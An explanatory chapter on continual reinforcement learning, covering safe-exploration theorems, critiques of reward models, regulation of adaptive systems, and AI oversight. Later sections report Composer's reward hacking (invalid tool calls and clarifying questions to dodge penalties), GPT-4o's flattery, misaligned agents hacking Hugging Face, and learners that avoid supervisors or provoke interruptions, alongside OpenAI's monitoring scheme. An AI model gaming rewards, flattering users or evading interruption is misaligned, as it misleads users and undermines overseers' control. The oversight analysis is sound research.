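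Even this modest aim turns out to be dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter assume that the true environment never offers nearly maximal rewards for ever. They then prove that, with probability 1, any given event either happens to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent or becomes inaccessible to it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to bring about its destruction, which they call being incapacitated. The proof works roughly as follows:

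1. Suppose the agent tried some course of action only a limited number of times, although it kept having the opportunity.
2. Some computable environment fits everything the agent has seen so far but gives maximal rewards for ever after one more try.
3. The agent must become optimal in that environment too, so it cannot ignore this possibility indefinitely. It therefore tries everything infinitely often.
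4. If one of these courses of action has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001, the chance of surviving 10,000 tries is about 1 in 22,000.

"Incapacitated" may be too strong a word, because it would also apply to an agent that had made itself perfectly safe. Cohen and colleagues argue, however, that an advanced agent in the real world could not make its own destruction impossible without losing a great deal of other ability. The theorem also covers only agents that are guaranteed to become optimal eventually in every computable environment. The natural response is to give up that guarantee, which can be done in several ways.

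A Bayesian agent can rely on its prior and stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other either never gives a reward or gives 1 every time after some unknown point. With a discount factor of 0.9, the uncertain action is worth trying at the start. But an agent that tries it without success at step 100 is then 99% sure that it will never give a reward, so further attempts are not worth giving up the certain 0.5. This agent may never get the better reward, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable if exploration is dangerous. Its safety depends on whether its prior gives enough weight to the real dangers.

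Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that explores only by letting a mentor choose its action. It defers more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. The mentor must be able to avoid the dangers in the environment but need not be an expert.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that, in the worst case, an agent with a mentor either keeps asking for help at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. But both the rate of questions and the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor go to zero if what is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones, and if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the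 agent could learn in a world without catastrophes.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extended this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, in environments with infinitely many states and some errors that cannot be undone. But learning may take an extremely long time. Their bound on regret over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions the agent uses to judge how similar two situations are. To reduce the average regret per step tenfold, T must grow by a factor of 10,000 if n is 1, and by a factor of 10²² if n is 10. A real agent might learn much faster than these worst-case figures, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

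Finally, a designer can make the agent cautious, for example by allowing only actions from which it can probably return. This rule forbids both actions in Heaven or Hell. More generally, it forbids every irreversible action, including worthwhile ones.

### Whether learning ends in a solution

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan use the word "dogma" for assumptions that shape the field, often without anyone defending them. They identify two besides the reward hypothesis. Researchers focus on environments, for which the Markov decision process is a standard model, and have no comparable model of an agent. Researchers also tend to treat learning as a search for a solution, so the agent can stop learning once it finds one. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan would abandon these two assumptions and use the reward hypothesis with more care.

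They suggest thinking of learning as adaptation, in which an agent keeps improving without ever reaching an optimum. This view is compatible with reward, and they quote Sutton and Barto's textbook, which explains that an agent can always try to increase its reward without ever achieving the maximum. But they do not say how to measure the progress of an agent that has no optimum to reach.

*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) proposes a measure called hindsight rationality. At each step, it compares the reward the agent can expect over the next H steps with what it could expect from the same point if it changed its policy in a specified way, such as always following one fixed policy. An agent is hindsight rational if the average gain from each change in a chosen set goes to zero or below. The measure does not assume that the agent can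 return to earlier states, and it evaluates the agent in the situations it actually meets.

The measure can also be very lenient. When the alternatives are fixed policies, it has the same weakness as static regret, and a courier who never adapts can pass. An agent in Hell also passes, because no change of policy would help it there. Bowling and Elelimy concede that the measure cannot rank agents, since different agents end up in different situations.

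A good defence of the standard view is that a fixed solution can prescribe endless adaptation, as the courier's best rule for updating a belief and choosing a route does. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the solution to any problem with a partly hidden state as a fixed mapping from beliefs to actions. A changing environment alone is therefore no reason to give up the idea of an optimal policy.

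The remaining question is whether anyone can find and use that policy. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi accept that learning can stop in checkers, which researchers have solved, because more learning cannot improve a program that plays perfectly. They argue that most deployed systems face environments too complex to solve, so a system should keep learning as long as it receives useful feedback.

One cited example is Cursor Tab, a program that suggests code. Its developers update it from users' responses every 1.5 to 2 hours. After this training, the program made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Training on feedback therefore seems to have helped, but these figures do not show whether learning that never stops works better than a single round of training.

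### Three readings of the models

How much these objections matter depends on what the models are for. Under a normative reading, they describe how an agent ought to choose, so evidence that people choose differently is not by itself an objection. Bowling and colleagues make this point about human irrationality, distinguishing people's goals from the behaviour by which they pursue them. Savage himself gave the inconsistent answers when he first met Allais's problem, but on reflection decided he had made a mistake and changed one of them. The Allais choices challenge the normative reading only if people can reasonably stand by them. Hyperbolic discounting challenges it even less, since the courier who loses two fees would have good reason to want to be consistent.

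Incomparable values are a more serious objection to the normative reading, because a person can be undecided without making a mistake. Large worlds are also an objection to it, since consistent beliefs are of little use if none is close to the truth. Irreversible mistakes are an objection to the advice to learn by trying everything, but not to maximizing expected reward. In the Heaven or Hell example, a well-informed agent would maximize its reward by choosing Heaven, but an uninformed agent could choose Hell without being irrational.

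If the models are read as descriptions of how people, animals or machines actually make decisions, Allais's problem and preference reversals are direct evidence against them. So are the limits on memory and computation, because no brain can consider every computable environment. Evidence that people learn faster when conditions are volatile supports the models' description of learning rates, but it does not show that people have a single reward or discount it at a constant rate.

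Economists often defend a third, "as if" reading. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that an expert billiard player shoots as if he knew the physics of the table, without doing the calculations. Similarly, a learner might behave as if it were maximizing a reward, whatever happens inside it. Under this reading, limits on computation matter only if they make the model's predictions inaccurate. Endless learning does not matter either, because the behaviour the model describes can include learning.

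This reading can fit almost any behaviour. If a policy π always chooses the same action in the same state, it is optimal under a reward of 1 for the action π chooses and 0 for every other action, however foolish the policy is. If the state includes the whole history, the same construction works for any agent that does not act at random. For the reading to rule out any behaviour, a researcher must decide in advance what counts as a reward, such as money or food. If the reward is money, people who give the popular answers to Allais's problem do not choose as if they maximized its expected utility. A researcher could restore the fit by adding a penalty for the regret of missing a guaranteed million, but would need evidence besides these choices that people feel that regret.

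## Adaptive systems under regulation and oversight

Before a medical device or an aircraft goes into service, a regulator usually approves it on the strength of tests. This works poorly for a continuing learner, a system whose parameters go on changing after release, for the following reason:

1. An approval rests on tests of how the system behaved.
2. A continuing learner's behaviour changes after the tests.
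3. The tests therefore stop supporting the approval, unless someone limits the changes or repeats the tests.

### What an approval covers

Suppose a delivery robot crosses 3,000 streets in testing without an accident. If its true accident rate were 1 in 1,000, it would have had only a 5% chance of doing so (0.999^3000), so the testers can be 95% confident that the rate is lower. But this calculation assumes that both the streets and the way the robot crosses them will stay as they were in the tests. Watkins and Dayan's theorem requires a similar assumption about the environment, but approving the robot based on these tests also requires one about the robot's behavior.

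Limiting how much an update can change the robot's decisions can preserve some of the evidence from testing. If an update alters the decision on at most 1 crossing in 10,000, the accident rate rises by at most 0.0001, even if every altered decision causes an accident. The testers can still be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.0011. A hundred such updates could raise that bound to 0.011, so the limit has to apply to the total difference from the tested version, not just to each update.

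Fixing the parameters doesn't fully solve the problem, because a system that can't adapt can fail when its environment changes, as the Half-Cheetah's policy did when researchers halved the friction in its joints. If a city begins to allow electric scooters on its pavements, a robot with fixed parameters will encounter crossings unlike any in its tests.

A system with fixed parameters can still change its behaviour through its memory. VariBAD does this by design, and so do language models that keep notes on earlier rounds. Testers who start every trial with an empty memory learn little about how the system will act after a year of use.

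Both cases show that the argument is too narrow, since an approval can lapse without any update. They also suggest a defence of continuing learners. If a system with a growing memory is a fixed rule applied to a growing history, so is a continuing learner, because its starting parameters and update rule determine how it responds to any experience. A regulator could approve the update rule instead of the current behaviour.

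In adaptive control, Hussain and colleagues proved that projection keeps the loop bounded whatever values the gain takes within its limits, provided that the plant belongs to a known class. Nobody has a comparable proof for a large neural network that learns from the public. In practice, the supervisors of such a network have to limit its changes or repeat the tests, and also monitor its surroundings.

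### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some of a device's future changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan together with its application to sell the device. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should have three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes that the manufacturer plans to make.
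- **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement those changes.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

An earlier version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), divides the protocol into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. It also recommends that the manufacturer trace each planned change to the part of the protocol that covers it.

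One of the agency's example scenarios is software that analyses X-rays to check the placement of feeding tubes. A plan for this software might allow retraining on images from a new type of scanner. The protocol might require the retrained version to detect at least 95% of misplaced tubes in unseen images from both old and new scanners. The impact assessment would discuss the risk that retraining makes the software worse on images from the old scanners. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application. The plan would not cover a change that lets the software also detect collapsed lungs. Jha explains in *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* that changes outside the authorized plan still require FDA review.

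The plan limits the changes and requires the tests to be repeated. The manufacturer has to describe each change before making it, so the plan suits a few planned updates better than software that may learn something nobody anticipated. The plan also mainly covers changes to the device, but the software may perform worse without any modification if a hospital starts treating sicker patients.

The idea of predetermined change control plans dates from a 2019 discussion paper. The FDA issued draft guidance in April 2023 and final guidance in December 2024. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a later version, issued on August 18, 2025. The guidance is not binding, but the plans have a basis in statute. In a webinar on the 2024 text, FDA staff explained that section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets manufacturers of any type of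 device make changes consistent with an authorized plan without a supplemental application.

Manufacturers used predetermined change control plans before the guidance existed. In 2020, the agency authorized Caption Guidance, a program that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The agency singled out this device in its 2021 action plan for AI in medical software, partly because the manufacturer had used such a plan.

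### European law and aviation

The European Union's AI Act (2024) includes adaptation in its definition of an AI system, which "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, must complete a conformity assessment before release to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. They must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

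The Act makes an exception, similar to the American plans, for high-risk systems that continue to learn. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The Act also requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. A pricing or lending system that learns from the results of its own decisions would need such protection, although the Act does not specify how to provide it.

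Under these rules, a frozen system whose performance declines because the world has changed does not need a new assessment on that ground, since the system itself has not been modified. The Act relies instead on a separate duty to monitor systems after sale. It is less clear whether a growing memory counts as a modification, and a provider could argue that the memory was part of the design from the start.

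None of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts.

The Act treats the most capable general-purpose models separately, as models with "systemic risk". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses such risks under the Act and a California law. The framework covers models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses only internally.

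In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguished "learned AI", which engineers train beforehand and then keep fixed, from "learning AI", which continues to learn in operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance of the same year covered models that developers train offline and freeze before approval, and left learning in service for later. Neither document is binding.

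The caution has a drawback, since adaptive controllers can help when an aircraft suffers damage nobody anticipated. But a fault in a learned update could affect every aircraft of a type on the same day. Engineers can inspect a frozen model for months before its first flight, but they don't have time to inspect the changes a model learns during a flight.

### A product that learns from its users

Software companies face fewer restrictions. Cursor, whose code-suggestion program already learns from users' responses, extended the method to Composer, a model that writes and edits code. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the announcement to March 2026. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle:

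1. Collect billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current version.
2. Turn the users' responses into rewards, and adjust all the model's weights.
3. Run the new version on a set of standard tests to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.
4. If the results are good, release it.

The cycle takes about five hours, partly so that the data come from nearly the same version of the system that is being trained on them. Jackson and colleagues expect training on older data to be harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. A long review between updates would therefore make learning less reliable.

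In a comparison between groups of users, the training increased the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13% and response time by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, and they measure user satisfaction, not code security.

Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward, which researchers call reward hacking. Composer calls tools, for instance to read a file, and its developers originally discarded examples with invalid calls. It began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided the negative reward. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

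In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. The rate of edits would have fallen sharply if the developers had not noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also less likely to go unnoticed, because real users complain. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is true, but the condition is hard to meet. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o showed that users can reward flattery. Composer's users typically respond within an hour of an edit, but a security flaw may take months to surface.

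The number of updates is also a problem. An update every five hours adds up to about 1,750 a year. If a serious fault gets past the tests in only one of every 1,000 updates, the chance of at least one such fault in a year is still 83%. Cursor is also exploring versions tailored to particular organizations, and a test of one customer's version would be only indirect evidence about another's.

OpenAI faced the same pressure, though it updated its models less often. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company planned in April 2025 to rely on automated tests, supplemented by in-depth reviews, because it increasingly updated models without fully retraining them. Automated tests can keep pace with these updates, but they cover only faults that someone has thought to test for, as the GPT-4o update showed that month.

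### Documenting what a system learns to do

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert et al., 2022) proposes a form of documentation for such systems. A Reward Report describes what the system optimizes, why its designers chose that goal, and what they assume about how people will respond. It also sets out how the designers will evaluate the system and when they will revisit their choices. The designers update the report as the system changes, whereas earlier proposals, such as "model cards", describe a finished model and the data behind it. Gilbert and colleagues wrote sample reports for a chatbot, a film recommender, a game-playing program and a traffic controller.

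For Composer, such a report could have stated that training discarded invalid tool calls and that the developers expected these calls to be accidental. A reviewer might then have asked what would happen if the model produced them on purpose. The later discovery and the fix would go into the same document, so the next reviewer could see which assumption had failed.

A report cannot stop a harmful update, and it may omit the assumption that matters most. It would also be hard to revise every five hours. A sensible compromise would be to revise it whenever the reward, the data rules or the users change, and to have software record each update.

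### Safety cases for training

Some recent proposals would put more of the burden of proof on the developer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. Tying the argument to a setting addresses the problem of the frozen system, because the argument no longer holds if the setting changes.

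Most safety cases concern a system about to enter service, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposes that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The proposal followed several security incidents, including one in July in which misaligned AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

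卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* reports that the documentation would cover how training discourages misaligned behaviour, how the developer isolates the model, and how it monitors the run. A member of another team would then write a dissent report that looks for gaps in the argument and independently estimates the risk. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, would review the case, and any one of them could veto the run.

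Two of the guidelines deal with change during an approved run by setting conditions for pausing it. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If a new problem, such as a security hole, might invalidate the safety case, the developer must have a plan ready to pause every run that depends on it.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft will be hard, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, criticizes how researchers have built AI safety cases and calls on them to rethink the foundations. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted the guidelines would be enough but thought they would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them. The reviewers with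 a veto are OpenAI's own executives, so outsiders depend on the company to apply the rules when doing so is expensive.

The guidelines are also limited to reinforcement learning and exclude the use of a model inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. OpenAI has since described a wider process in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026. The company reports that it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. It relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and other controls once the model has wider access.

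Reviews at fixed stages can miss large changes in a model within a stage. OpenAI's leaders later proposed tying reviews to capability instead. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set capability threshold. The main measure would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, alongside other evaluations.

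Perplexity may be a poor trigger for oversight of adaptive systems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. It could also miss improvements from a model's memory. The proposal to use perplexity thresholds does not specify who would enforce them.

OpenAI's monitoring system is an example of constant rechecking. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible concerns to automated investigators, which study the whole sequence of events. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within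 another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

The second stage is necessary because harmful actions are rare. Suppose one action in a million is harmful, and the classifiers flag 99% of harmful actions and 0.1% of harmless ones. Among 10 million actions, they would correctly flag about 10 and wrongly flag about 10,000. Staff could not investigate that many alerts at half an hour each, and a rule that paused the run at every alert would keep it stopped almost permanently.

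### What a learner makes of an interruption

A continuing learner also learns from what happens when people stop it. What it learns depends on its update rule. Compare Q-learning with Sarsa, a similar method that uses the next action the learner actually takes:

Q-learning's target: r + γ max over b of Q(s',b)

Sarsa's target: r + γ Q(s',a'), where a' is the next action taken

Suppose a delivery robot can take the main road for a reward of 6 or a shortcut through a park. Halfway across the park, it can carry on for a reward of 10 or turn back for a reward of 0. On half of the trips, a supervisor makes it turn back because children are playing on the path. There is no discounting.

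Q-learning assigns the shortcut a value of 10 because its update uses the best action available in the park, which is to carry on. Sarsa assigns it a value of 5 because it averages over what the robot actually did, including the forced returns. A robot using Sarsa therefore switches to the main road and learns to avoid the place where people interrupt it.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, call a learner safely interruptible if interruptions do not prevent it from eventually learning the policy that would be best without them. They prove that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions and that ordinary Sarsa does not. A modified Sarsa does, if its update uses the action its own policy would have chosen rather than the action the interruption forced.

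The proof for Q-learning still requires the learner to meet Watkins and Dayan's conditions, despite the interruptions. It also requires an environment with finitely many states, in which the learner can get from any state to any other. Supervisors may eventually interrupt the learner almost every time, provided the frequency rises slowly enough for it to keep gathering experience. The theorem does not cover neural networks or environments in which a single mistake cannot be undone.

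The result also depends on how the system records an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong treat it as a temporary change in the learner's action, as if the robot had chosen to turn back. If the supervisor instead blocks the path after the robot has chosen to carry on, Q-learning records that carrying on earns a reward of 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, so it values the shortcut at 5 too. Because this method treats the supervisor as part of the environment, the robot learns to avoid supervisors as it would avoid mud.

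It is also not always desirable for a learner to ignore interruptions. The Q-learning robot will keep entering the park, so the supervisor has to keep stopping it. If the designers want it to learn to turn back when children are on the path, they have to put that in the reward. Safe interruptibility also gives the robot no reason to keep the supervisor's off switch working. The robot gains nothing by disabling the switch, but it will still take the fastest route even if doing so happens to damage the switch.

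If designers delete interrupted trips from the training data, the robot receives no penalty for them. It could then learn to provoke an interruption whenever a delivery is going badly, much as Composer learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

The AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able, where appropriate, to stop it safely. It does not address what a system that keeps learning should learn from being stopped.

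### A monitoring plan

Suppose the X-ray software described earlier goes on learning after release. It reads 1,000 images a week. In the approval tests it was wrong on 5% of images, and the hospital considers 10% unacceptable. A plan for supervising it starts with what to log for each image:

- the version of the parameters, and any stored memory that the software used;
- the image, the software's answer, and whether a doctor overrode it;
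- the training signal from the case, even if the training process later discarded it;
- the correct answer, if the image was among those that radiologists checked.

OpenAI's guidelines recommend write-once storage for such records, so that neither a person nor an AI system can alter them afterwards.

Each week, radiologists check 100 images that they pick at random, without using the software's own confidence to choose them. If the error rate is still 5%, they will find 5 errors on average, and if it has doubled, they will find 10. The hospital must decide how many errors should trigger an alarm. The binomial distribution gives these averages:

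| Alarm if errors reach | Time between false alarms | Delay if the rate doubles | Extra errors before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 16 weeks | 1.5 weeks | 74 |
| 11 | 87 weeks | 2.4 weeks | 120 |
| 13 | 683 weeks | 5.0 weeks | 252 |

The last column counts errors beyond the usual 5% across all 1,000 weekly images. If the rate doubles about once a year, raising the threshold from 9 to 11 adds about 17 errors for each false alarm it avoids, and raising it from 11 to 13 adds about 250. If a false alarm means a day of manual work and an error may result in a feeding tube in a lung, 11 is a reasonable choice, but 13 is hard to justify.

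Small deteriorations can do more damage than large ones because they take longer to detect. With the threshold at 11, a rise from 5% to 7% takes 11 weeks to detect on average and causes about 220 extra errors, compared with 120 when the rate doubles. A test that accumulates evidence over several weeks, like those for detecting changes in a bandit's rewards, would detect a small rise sooner. Increasing the number of images checked to 200 a week and the threshold to 18 also shortens the delay after a doubling, from 2.4 weeks to 1.4, while false alarms stay about as frequent as before (one every 83 weeks).

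These figures assume that errors are independent, but one faulty scanner could cause ten errors in a week and set off an alarm even though the software had not changed. Some errors should also trigger an immediate review, such as when the software passes a misplaced tube as safe and the tube injures a patient.

After an alarm, the hospital can check whether the learner or the hospital itself has changed by running a frozen copy of the approved version on the same 100 images. Suppose the current version makes 12 errors. If the frozen copy makes 5, recent learning probably caused the extra errors, and the hospital can return to the approved version. If the frozen copy makes 13, the images or the patients have probably changed, so going back would not help, and radiologists should read the images themselves until a new version passes the tests.

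This comparison works because both versions can be run on the same image. It would be less informative for a delivery robot or a pricing program, where the frozen copy's choices would have led to different events.
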